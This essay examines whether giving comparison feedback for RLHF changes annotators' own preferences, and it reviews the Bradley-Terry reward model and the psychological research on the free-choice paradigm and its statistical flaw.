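# Whether giving feedback changes the values that preference learning tries to measure

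## What preference learning assumes about the people who give feedback

Preference learning means training an AI system on human judgments of which of two or more outputs is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers use the judgments to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train an AI model to produce outputs that score well. The judgments come from annotators, who are usually paid. Developers adopted the method because most people can recognise a helpful answer or a kind tone, but nobody can write a formula for one.

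Preference learning assumes that each judgment reports a preference the annotator already holds. Research in psychology gives two reasons to doubt this. People often seem to form a preference while they answer, and some experiments suggest that choosing an option, or merely believing that one chose it, changes what a person later prefers. If annotation has the same effect, a company that collects comparisons is changing its annotators as well as learning from them. Whether this happens, and how much, is an empirical question.

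### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a colleague presented the user's work as her own, and asks what to do. An annotator reads this prompt and two responses. Response A advises the user to raise the matter with the colleague today. Response B advises the user to wait, collect evidence and talk to a manager. The annotator clicks A.

The instructions partly determine what an annotator's click expresses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and asked them to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. The contractors judged on a stranger's behalf and under written guidelines, so their clicks mixed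 personal taste with a guess about what someone else wanted. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had them rank four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The software then stores the choice and little else. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. For each comparison, they stored the two clips and a weight for each. A clear choice gave all the weight to one clip, and a verdict of "equally good" split it evenly. If the person could not compare the clips, they left the pair out of the database. Present-day records are similar. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. Some interfaces also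 record how strongly the annotator prefers one response, but Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, notes that developers have reduced such scales to a binary label before fitting the reward model.

To turn labels into scores, engineers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and a reward model $r$:

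$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator picked. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a predicted chance of about 0.73 that the annotator clicks A. If the annotator clicks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the difference a little. If the annotator clicks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the difference by nearly three times as much. With 73 clicks for A and 27 for B, these changes cancel out when the difference is almost exactly 1, which is the logarithm of 73/27. The fitted difference is therefore the log odds of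 the clicks. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

In the last stage, the AI model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI model to raise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved too far from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise the score learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs 85 percent of the time over those of the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

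### The assumption

In the formula, the score depends only on the prompt and the response. It has no term for the annotator, the date, or the comparisons the annotator made earlier. Christiano and colleagues describe the reward as a "latent factor" that explains the person's judgments. Preference learning thus assumes that the preference exists before the question is asked and that answering does not change it.

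If an annotator had no preference before being asked, the label may reflect the question as much as the person. If answering changes the annotator's preferences, the thousandth label reflects somewhat different preferences from the first, but the loss weights both equally. Annotators have many opportunities to change in this way. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, and Lambert describes a typical commercial contract as lasting six weeks, with a new batch of labels every week.

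Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They divide the usual view into three claims: each person has a preference about a response, the task captures it, and pooling many annotators recovers the true signal when they disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the third claim, arguing that disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, citing inconsistent ratings in two real preference datasets. None of the three claims covers how answering affects the annotator afterwards. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the same subject, asserts on a slide that preferences drift "during and after labeling", but doesn't estimate how much.

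Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably do draw on stable preferences. For example, an annotator who prefers a correct sum to a wrong one already had that preference before making the comparison. The assumption that preferences are stable can therefore be harmless in most cases even if it is false in general. It is doubtful when reasonable people weigh things differently, such as when they judge whether to confront the colleague.

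### Human feedback in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. The main alternative for such judgments is AI feedback, where a model supplies the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses, a model judges outputs against written principles. Anthropic describes the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming at the values in a document of such principles. But Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and says that chats may enter training when users give feedback with the thumbs buttons.

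Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may matter less as training relies more on answers that a program can check, but say it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Those areas also have the most value-laden comparisons, so the assumption still matters even if human labels are a shrinking share of the data.

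### Four explanations of a changed answer

Two weeks later, the same annotator sees the prompt about the colleague again, with the same two responses, and this time chooses B. The database now holds two contradictory labels, which could have at least four explanations.

When an annotator's choice changes, the cause may be a random error, such as a misclick or a skimmed response. Such errors have no direction, so they cancel out over enough labels. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, since people still make mistakes when one option is far better. This caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95 percent. The field tends to treat other changes as error too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time, as a common source of error in preference data, and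 recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. But drift can have a direction, and calibrating annotators back to the old standard assumes that standard was right.

The situation may have changed the answer without changing the preference. An answer shift is any change in what a person reports, whatever its cause and however brief. For example, response B may have appeared first this time, an AI-suggested label may have appeared beside it, or the annotator may have already done 200 comparisons that day. In these cases, the old answer returns when the cause is removed. If the same influence affects every annotator, collecting more labels does not help, and the reward model learns the effect of that influence along with the preference.

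A third possibility is that the annotator had no settled preference to distort. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. On this account, the annotator thought about honesty between colleagues the first time and about the risk of a false accusation the second. The classic statement of the idea is *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Slovic, who thinks the evidence favours the view that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them. The Bradley-Terry model instead assumes that people already have fixed preferences, which they report with some error.

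The evidence came largely from gambles. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. People first chose between the bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. This violates procedure invariance, the requirement in utility theory that both methods rank the bets in the same order. Slovic favours the explanation that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the odds.

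The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the finding of preference reversals, with better incentives and controls for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators also make repeated judgments, but no market penalizes them for contradicting themselves.

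A constructed preference still has some value as data. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has shown a weak but measurable preference, and training on it can be defensible. The gambles are evidence against the idea that the preference existed before the question, but they don't show whether answering the question changes people's later preferences.

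A more deflating version of the problem, from political science, is that some people who answer questions may have no view to measure. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) examined a survey that put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, where coin flips would give 10. Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answers should have predicted better. The pattern fitted a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who answered as though flipping a coin. Later writers use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who hold no view. The fit was almost perfect for a question about government and private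 business in fields like housing and electric power. It was looser on other questions, where Converse supposed that a small group was really changing its mind.

Christopher Achen disputed Converse's reading, arguing that the opinions were stable and the questions vague. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, asked people in two interviews a month apart what came to mind as they considered three policy questions. People made about four relevant remarks per question, and about two thirds of people raised points on both sides across the two interviews. On this account, people whose answers change have too many considerations in mind rather than too few, which brings Converse's finding close to Slovic's. But few people in the study changed their answers, perhaps because the interviewers had made them stop and think, so the support is suggestive at best. The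 labels used to train a reward model can't be used to tell these explanations apart. If annotators' clicks divide evenly between two responses, the fitted difference in reward is zero, whether the annotators found the responses equally good, felt torn, or had no opinion.

Finally, the annotator's values may have shifted. A value shift is a change in what a person cares about that outlasts the task and affects judgments the task did not cover. After two weeks of rewarding cautious advice, the annotator might care more about caution and give a friend different advice than before. Of the four explanations, this is the strongest claim and the easiest to make too soon. Ordinary quality checks are also worst at recognising it. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, treat low consistency over time as a sign of a non-attitude. Their check would mistake a value shift between the two rounds of questions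 for a non-attitude, and it would not detect a shift that happened before the first round.

### Three tests for a value shift

An experiment on job offers shows how a preference can really change without a value shift. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as the commute, the office and the salary. The students then chose between two offers that combined those features, and rated the features again. Their ratings had moved in favour of the offer they chose. A week later, their ratings of how desirable the features were had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the change faded within 15 minutes.

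If the study had ended when the students chose a job, it would have reported that choosing changes preferences. So one test is whether the change outlasts the session, with a delay of days or weeks rather than minutes. One kind of rating in this study had mostly not recovered after a week. The students had also rated how much each feature of the jobs mattered. For features on which their chosen job was the worse one, that rating fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still only 4.75 a week later. With 28 people, this could be a lasting effect or chance.

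This design cannot show which explanation is right, because every student made the choice. To test whether giving feedback caused the change, the experimenter also has to assign people at random to give feedback or not, then compare the groups. Without that comparison, ratings could have changed because people had rated the same things before, because extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones, or because of something in the news. Studies of annotators also have to account for who quits. If people who dislike cautious advice leave after a week, the remaining annotators will look more cautious as a group even though none of them has changed.

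A change in values must also show up in judgments that the task did not include. An annotator who clicks B again a month later may remember the earlier click or the guidelines and want to be consistent. That lasting shift would affect the labels, but it would show only that the annotator had learned how to answer that question. Better evidence would come from a new dilemma in a different setting, where no guidelines apply and annotators answer only for themselves. They could be asked to advise a real person, or to make a choice that requires them to give something up. If weeks of labelling changed those answers too, compared with the answers of people randomly assigned not to do the task, remembering earlier answers and following guidelines would not be enough to explain the change.

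## The free-choice experiment and the flaw in it

Most of the evidence that choosing changes what people like comes from one experimental design, the free-choice paradigm. People rate several items, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate the items again. For about fifty years, psychologists attributed the change in ratings to the choice. The design has a statistical flaw that a study of annotators could easily repeat.

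### Brehm's experiment

Brehm reported the original experiment in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). He told 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota that they were taking part in consumer research. Each inspected eight products worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, and rated the desirability of each from 1 to 8. Brehm then offered most of the students a choice between two of the products as payment. He pretended to take the pair from a random list, but he had picked one product that the student had rated fairly high and another that she had rated lower. The gap was about one point for some students, which made the choice hard, and two or three points for others.

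Once a student had chosen, Brehm boxed the product, tied it with string and put it with her belongings, so she would believe she owned it. Each student then read short invented reports on the good and bad points of four products. For about half of those who had made a choice, the four included the two they had chosen between. Finally, with everything out of sight, each student rated all eight products again.

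Psychologists call the result spreading of alternatives: the rise in the chosen item's rating minus the rise in the rejected item's rating. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the first and second ratings of the chosen item, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for those of the rejected item:

$$\text{spreading} = (C_2 - C_1) - (R_2 - R_1)$$

If the chosen item goes from 6 to 6.5 and the rejected item from 5 to 4.5, spreading is 1. Brehm's averages, after a correction for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle, were:

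| Gap between the products | Reports covered them | Chosen item | Rejected item | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 point | No | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| About 1 point | Yes | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| 2 or 3 points | No | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| 2 or 3 points | Yes | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Brehm was testing his adviser Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they hold inconsistent attitudes or act against them. A student who takes the toaster and gives up the lamp has acted against everything she liked about the lamp. She can ease the discomfort by liking the lamp less or the toaster more. The more she liked the lamp, the more discomfort she feels, so hard choices should produce more spreading than easy ones. Brehm's data showed this difference, but it was statistically significant only among students who had read reports on the two products.

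Brehm also tested whether people like a product more just because they own it. He gave 30 students a product without offering a choice, and after the correction their average rating of it did not change. That seemed to leave the choice itself as the cause. Daryl Bem proposed another explanation in 1967, self-perception theory, in which people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose. In both theories, the choice causes the change in liking.

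### How sorting by choice creates spreading

In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the experiment would find spreading even among people whose preferences never change. They made three assumptions:

1. Ratings partly reflect preferences. In the simpler version of the argument, a person's ratings of an item are correct on average.
2. Choices partly reflect preferences. Someone who prefers B to A will choose B more than half the time.
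3. Ratings are an imperfect measure of preferences. Someone who prefers B to A will sometimes fail to rate B higher.

Suppose a student's true liking is 6 for product A and 8 for product B, and neither ever changes. In her first ratings, she happens to rate A too high and B too low, giving both a 7, so the experimenter sees a tie. But she still likes B more, so she has a 90 percent chance of choosing it. (If these values were Bradley-Terry scores, the difference of 2 would give 88 percent.) Her second ratings will average 6 for A and 8 for B, because the errors in her first ratings were random.

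| Choice | Chance | Chosen item | Rejected item | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 6 | +2 |
| A | 0.1 | 7 to 6 | 7 to 8 | −2 |

The expected spreading is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points, even though preferences don't change. For any two items with tied first ratings, the expected spreading is $d(2p - 1)$, where $d$ is the true difference in liking and $p$ is the chance of choosing the better-liked item. It is zero only if the person likes both items equally or chooses at random.

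The experiment is flawed because the student's own preference determines which item is called "chosen", when chance should determine it. As a result, the "chosen" group fills up with items that she underrated the first time, and the "rejected" group with items that she overrated.

Brehm's correction does not solve this. He estimated the drift in ratings from products that the student had not been offered, which shows how far a rating of 7 moves on average. It can't show which of two products rated 7 was rated too low, but the student's choice gives a clue. He also left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. This does not remove the bias, because the remaining students' choices agreed with their first ratings, so they are more likely to really prefer the higher-rated product than a group not selected by choice. Brehm found that the 48 students' ratings had, if anything,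 also moved in favour of what they chose, which he took as reassurance. But fixed preferences predict the same movement, because a student who picks the lower-rated product has probably underrated it.

Chen and Risen showed the effect of sorting people by their choices. They had 40 students in Chicago rank 15 art prints twice, then choose between the two prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. The students didn't know during the rankings that they would face this choice. From the first ranking to the second, the average gap between the two prints shrank by only 0.1 of a place. But the 29 students who later chose the 7th-ranked print had already moved it an average of 1.14 places further ahead of the other, and the 11 who later chose the 9th-ranked print had already moved it up by an average of 3.36 places relative to the other. The choice can't have caused these changes, because they came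 before it. Yet a researcher who followed Brehm's rule and kept only the 29 would have reported spreading of more than one place.

### A simulation with fixed preferences

Nobody can observe a real person's true liking for an item, but a programmer can set a simulated person's liking and keep it constant. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran the experiment on ten simulated people with 80 items each. They generated each first rating by adding random error to the person's true liking for the item and rounding the result to a ten-point scale. They then paired items with identical ratings. The simulated people chose between the paired items and then rated everything again, with new random error at each step. The standard deviation of the error was half that of the true likings. Over 10,000 repetitions, the chosen items received higher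 second ratings on average than the rejected ones, though no true liking had changed.

The simulation also reproduced the finding that had seemed most distinctive of dissonance. Spreading was clear after hard choices, between items with the same rating, and almost absent after easy ones, between items rated more than two points apart. If someone rates one item 8 and another 3, she will nearly always choose the 8, and the experimenter learns almost nothing from it. When the ratings are tied, the choice is the only evidence of which item she prefers. Brehm's prediction about hard choices therefore also follows from fixed preferences, so confirming it doesn't favour dissonance.

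The finer details also matched. When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's. Dissonance theory predicts this, since giving up something good or accepting something bad should cause discomfort. But the pattern also has a statistical explanation. High ratings tend to include some upward error, so both attractive items drift down the second time, which hides the chosen item's rise and adds to the rejected item's fall. Low ratings drift up, which hides the rejected item's fall and adds to the chosen item's rise.

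Izuma and Murayama then varied the error in each phase. Error in the first ratings increases false spreading because items with very different true likings can end up tied. Without that error, tied items would be equally liked, and the choice would reveal no difference between them. Error in the second ratings reduces false spreading by masking the true difference between the items. On an unlimited scale this error would average out, as in the worked example, but a ten-point scale cuts off extreme ratings and so draws the averages together. False spreading is therefore greatest when rating error is moderate. Error in the choice always reduces false spreading, and eliminates it if people choose at random. Because the amount of false spreading depends on how carefully the participants rated and chose, a reader can't subtract a standard amount from an old result.

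### The theorem and its correction

Chen and Risen stated as a theorem that, under the three assumptions, people with stable preferences will always show positive spreading on average. Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) showed that this is false. Chen and Risen's main proof goes wrong when the items did not start out tied. It assumes that if someone first rates B two points above A, her second ratings will also be two points apart on average. Part of the first gap is usually rating error, so the second gap will be smaller on average.

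For example, suppose a student's true liking is 6 for A and 7 for B, but she first rates them 6 and 8. She chooses B 90 percent of the time, and her rating of B then falls from 8 to 7 while A stays at 6, for a spreading of −1. In the other 10 percent she chooses A, and the spreading is +1. The average is −0.8. Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a full model that meets all three assumptions and found negative average spreading for items first rated two points apart. In a larger simulation, with ratings from 1 to 19, false spreading was positive for small gaps and negative for gaps of two points or more. They also proved that part of the theorem still holds when the first ratings are identical. False spreading is then positive on average, provided that the errors in ratings and choices are independent and that tied items aren't always equally liked.

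Chen and Risen anticipated the shrinking gap in an appendix, where they compared people who choose with a control group who rate twice and never choose. Alós-Ferrer and Shi reject that version as well, but their counterexample to it uses tied items, one of which is generally better liked, so the gap grows instead of shrinking. The comparison with a control group would still mislead researchers in their main counterexample. Suppose each rating has a 20 percent chance of being a point too high and a 20 percent chance of being a point too low, and people choose against their preference 10 percent of the time. Their formulas then give average spreading of −0.20 for people who choose and −0.33 for people who don't. A researcher would conclude that choosing had pushed the items apart by 0.13 points, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

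Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed, but they think the old experiments together still provide some evidence that choosing changes preferences. If the flaw can produce spreading in either direction, experiments on people with fixed preferences should often have found negative spreading, yet psychologists have reported positive spreading for decades. They acknowledge that journals may not have published the negative results. The argument is also weakened by dissonance researchers' preference for items with close ratings, where the flaw tends to produce positive spreading. Brehm's pairs with larger rating gaps are a better test because the flaw should add little spreading there. Spreading for those pairs was 0.62 in one condition and 0.11 in the other, which is at most weak evidence of a real effect.

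### What happens to the older studies

Spreading above zero does not by itself show that anyone's preference changed. This matters most where researchers drew surprising conclusions from such spreading. In a 2001 study, people with amnesia ranked the art prints they had chosen higher than before and the ones they had rejected lower, which suggested that people can reduce dissonance without remembering the choice that caused it. But Chen and Risen point out that their own students, who also showed spreading, could not have remembered the choice because they made it after both rankings.

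A study by Egan, Santos and Bloom of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys has the same problem in another form. The children chose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They took the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time, against 53 percent for children who had been given a sticker instead of choosing. The researchers expected 50 percent if the first choice had not changed the children's preferences. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose a child takes A over B. Of the six possible orders of preference, three fit that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C beats B in two of them, so a child whose preferences are fixed should take B only about a third of the time. Some error in the choices would put the figure between a third and a half, which is consistent with the observed 37 percent.

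Measuring liking through brain activity has the same problem. Sharot and colleagues reported in 2009 that activity in the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, differed more between chosen and rejected options after a choice than before it. If that activity predicts choices imperfectly, it is another noisy measure of preference, and sorting the options by choice will make the difference grow even if preferences stay the same.

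The flaw is less of a problem for comparisons between conditions. Many experiments tested whether spreading grows when, for example, a choice is more important or harder to reverse. Izuma and Murayama think such differences may be valid if participants were assigned to conditions at random, because the false spreading should then be the same in each condition and cancel out. It won't cancel if the manipulation changes how accurately people rate or choose. In the worked example, a student who follows her preference 90 percent of the time shows false spreading of 1.6 points, but at 70 percent it would be 0.8. If telling people that a choice matters makes them choose more carefully, it could double the measured effect without changing what anyone likes.

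Researchers who compare cultures can't even assign participants to groups at random. Several studies found less spreading among Japanese than North American participants, which psychologists read as a cultural difference in dissonance. Chen and Risen suggest that the difference could instead come from how closely people's choices follow their personal preferences. Other research had found that Indian participants' choices did so less closely than North Americans', and if the same is true in Japan, it would reduce false spreading there. They concede that this explanation doesn't fit every finding. For example, affirming people's sense of self reduces spreading, and it also reduces dissonance effects in experiments that don't have the flaw. For existing data, they propose checking whether the groups chose the lower-rated item equally often and whether their two sets of rankings were equally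 consistent.

The flaw affects only experiments that sort people or items by a real choice. In another classic design, students write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel that they agreed freely move towards the essay's position more than those who had to write it. Nearly everyone agrees to write, so agreeing doesn't separate students who were already sympathetic from the rest. The evidence for dissonance therefore doesn't depend entirely on Brehm's design, although choosing between two options is much closer to annotation than writing an essay is.

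If a company asked annotators to score two responses, compare them and score them again, the score of the preferred response would tend to rise relative to the other, even if the annotators' preferences stayed fixed. Chen and Risen assume only that choices are noisy signs of a fixed preference, and the Bradley-Terry model already treats comparisons this way. To show that annotation changes annotators' preferences, researchers would have to find a larger shift in scores than fixed preferences would produce. Psychologists have since redesigned the free-choice experiment to remove the shift that occurs without any change in preference. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled the results in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*.

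## Whether choosing changes liking once the flaw is removed

Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 experiments designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Psychologists have corrected the free-choice experiment in several ways, and each correction has its own weaknesses. The corrected experiments also measure different things, since some study people who really choose and others study people who only think they have.

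### Choosing before or after the second rating

The rate-rate-choose control leaves the flaw in place and measures it. One group rates the items, chooses, and rates again, while the other rates twice and then chooses. Researchers sort the items by choice in both groups, so if preferences are fixed, both groups should show about the same false spreading. If choosing also changes preferences, the group that chose before the second rating should show more.

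The 40 Chicago students who ranked art prints twice and then chose were a control group of this kind. Chen and Risen had another 40 students make their choice after the first ranking and before the second. Spreading averaged 2.20 places in this second group and 1.75 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. When Chen and Risen analyzed the same data by Brehm's method, dropping the 12 students in the second group who had picked their lower-ranked print and comparing the rest with the whole control group, the difference became statistically significant.

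The students may have had little to justify, because they made a dozen choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters they picked. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second study with 100 students, who knew they would get whichever print they chose. Spreading was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. If choosing had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold.

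The control works only if both groups choose with the same amount of error, because careless choices produce less false spreading. In the first study, 30 percent of the early choosers and 28 percent of the late choosers picked the print they had ranked lower, so the groups matched well. A match is harder to assume when the two choices are far apart in time.

### Choosing blind

In a blind choice, people choose without any information about the options, so the choice can't reveal what they already liked. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 for how happy they would be there. The experimenters then told them that pairs of destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred. To make this believable, they showed people a real paper on subliminal decisions.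 The screen actually flashed strings of symbols for two milliseconds. After each button press, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated the same, with a star above the one on the side they had picked.

Ratings of the starred destinations rose afterwards, and ratings of the others stayed the same. In two further experiments, with 39 people in total, a computer openly made the choice and people pressed a button to show which destination it had picked. Their ratings did not change, which suggests that choosing changes people's ratings only if they believe the choice was their own.

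The effect was small, at most about a tenth of a point on the six-point scale. The rise for chosen destinations was statistically significant, but spreading, the difference between chosen and rejected destinations, fell just short of significance. Blind choice also leaves out the weighing of options that makes up most of an ordinary decision. Because people believed the choice came from their own hidden taste, someone who saw a star above Greece had a reason to conclude that she preferred Greece. The experiment may therefore show more about how people respond to false evidence about their preferences than about the effect of choosing.

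Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, repeated the blind choice with computer-generated faces and varied the question. Ratings of the chosen faces rose when 20 people picked the face they preferred, but did not change when another 20 picked the face they did not prefer. In a third experiment, people picked the preferred face on some trials and the rounder face on others. Ratings rose for faces picked as preferred, while faces picked as rounder were rated slightly lower relative to the faces beside them. Selecting a face is therefore not enough to make people like it more.

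This matters for annotation because annotators often judge by a standard other than their own taste, as OpenAI's contractors did. If judging for a stranger is more like picking the rounder face than picking the preferred one, it may have little effect on the annotator's own preferences. The face experiments don't show which kind of choice it resembles more.

Silver, Stahl and colleagues (2020), in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, also tried the design on infants, in seven experiments with 189 participants. Cho (2024), in *A Review of Studies on the Neurocognitive Mechanism of Choice-Induced Judgment Change*, gives their ages as 10 to 20 months and describes the method. Infants took one of two toys that they seemed to like about equally, and later avoided the one they had left. They did not avoid it when someone else had made the first choice. The choices were blind, so the sorting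 problem in the earlier sticker experiment with four-year-olds should not arise.

A study that uses blind choice can still go wrong when it measures preferences afterward. In an earlier study, Egan and colleagues had four-year-olds choose a toy blind and then measured their preferences with a second blind choice. Izuma and Murayama point out that the second choice can't show what a child likes, because it was also blind.

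### Choosing between other items

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues devised a third correction, implicit choice, in which people never choose between the two items being compared. Suppose a participant rates items A and B equally. She then chooses between A and something she rated higher, so she will probably reject A, and between B and something she rated lower, so she will probably choose B. If choosing changes liking, her rating of B should then rise relative to her rating of A.

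The researchers' main analysis left out cases where people did not choose as expected. Izuma and Murayama object that this brings back part of the flaw, because someone who chooses B over A, as expected, is a little more likely to have liked B better from the start. But the researchers also ran an analysis that kept every case and treated B as the chosen item whatever the person had done, so it sorted nobody by their choices. Liking for B still rose relative to A. This analysis can't show how large the effect is, because it counts some rejected items as chosen. It also can't show whether choosing was necessary, since merely seeing A beside something better may have reduced its appeal.

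### How large the effect is

Researchers pool studies like these by converting each result to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary).

| Studies pooled | Number | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, reported in an earlier meta-analysis | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Corrected, pooled by Izuma and Murayama in 2013 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
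| Corrected, pooled by Enisman and colleagues in 2021 | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

The four studies in the 2013 estimate were Chen and Risen's two, the holiday experiments, and a brain-imaging study in which Izuma's group used the rate-rate-choose control with pictures of food. The intervals of the two corrected estimates overlap, and both intervals lie below the uncorrected one. Correcting the flaw therefore seems to remove a third or more of the apparent effect, but not all of it.

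If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a randomly picked person who chose before the second rating will show more spreading than a randomly picked person who chose after it about 61 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The pooled effect is about the same size as the one in Chen and Risen's second study, where the difference of one place in a ranking of 15 corresponds to a d of about 0.38.

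Many experiments average over dozens of choices per person, which evens out random error and raises d, so the same d can describe a smaller change in any one item. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people make 50 choices each between snack foods. Spreading averaged about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They had no rate-rate-choose control, but they compared their results with simulations and concluded that the flaw could not explain all of the spreading.

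The 2021 estimate is based on 2,191 people, or about 51 per study. Enisman and colleagues found no evidence that unpublished failures explain the result. But they pooled studies that corrected for the flaw in different ways. If some of those corrections leave part of the flaw in place, as Izuma and Murayama argue implicit choice does, the estimate of 0.40 is somewhat too high.

### How long it lasts

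A ten-minute shift in an annotator's ratings is a much smaller problem than a change in preferences that lasts for years. The best-known evidence of a lasting effect is a later study led by Sharot, in which people rated holiday destinations again two and a half to three years after choosing. Nakamura and Kawabata cite this study, and a study of odours in which the change lasted a week, as signs that the change is stable.

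False spreading need not fade over time. It comes from a preference that existed before the choice, so it will last a week or three years if that preference does. Evidence that spreading lasts is therefore useful only if a control removes the false part. Izuma and Murayama list the odour study among those most exposed to the flaw.

The three-year study had a control in which people made new choices after the final rating, three years after the choices they were meant to match. Each set of choices reflected people's tastes at the time. Izuma and Murayama argue that the two sets could contain different amounts of error, and so produce different amounts of false spreading. They also note that the researchers reported more spreading than in the control on the first day, but did not report a significant difference after three years. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that choosing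 changes preferences for years.

Shorter studies, such as the job-offer experiments by Simon and colleagues, suggest that much of the change fades quickly. Lee and Holyoak saw it fade within a single session. Some of their participants rated both snacks while choosing between them, and spreading at that moment averaged 4.0 points in one version of the task and 6.5 in the other. By the final ratings, it had fallen to about 2 points in both. Some of the drop may come from the method, because people in the 6.5-point version indicated their choice by rating one snack above the other, so they had to move the sliders apart to answer.

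### Why it might happen

In both traditional explanations, cognitive dissonance and self-perception, liking changes after the choice. Both fit Sharot and colleagues' finding that ratings did not change when a computer chose, since people have no reason to justify a computer's choice and learn nothing about themselves from it.

Self-perception also seems to predict that the effect will disappear when people learn that their choice was meaningless. Nakamura and Kawabata tested this in a fourth experiment with 22 people. Before the second rating, they told participants, in writing and in person, that the choices had been random and had nothing to do with the faces shown afterwards. Ratings of the "chosen" faces still rose. People may have updated their liking when they chose and failed to undo it later. Every participant received the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation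 weakened the effect.

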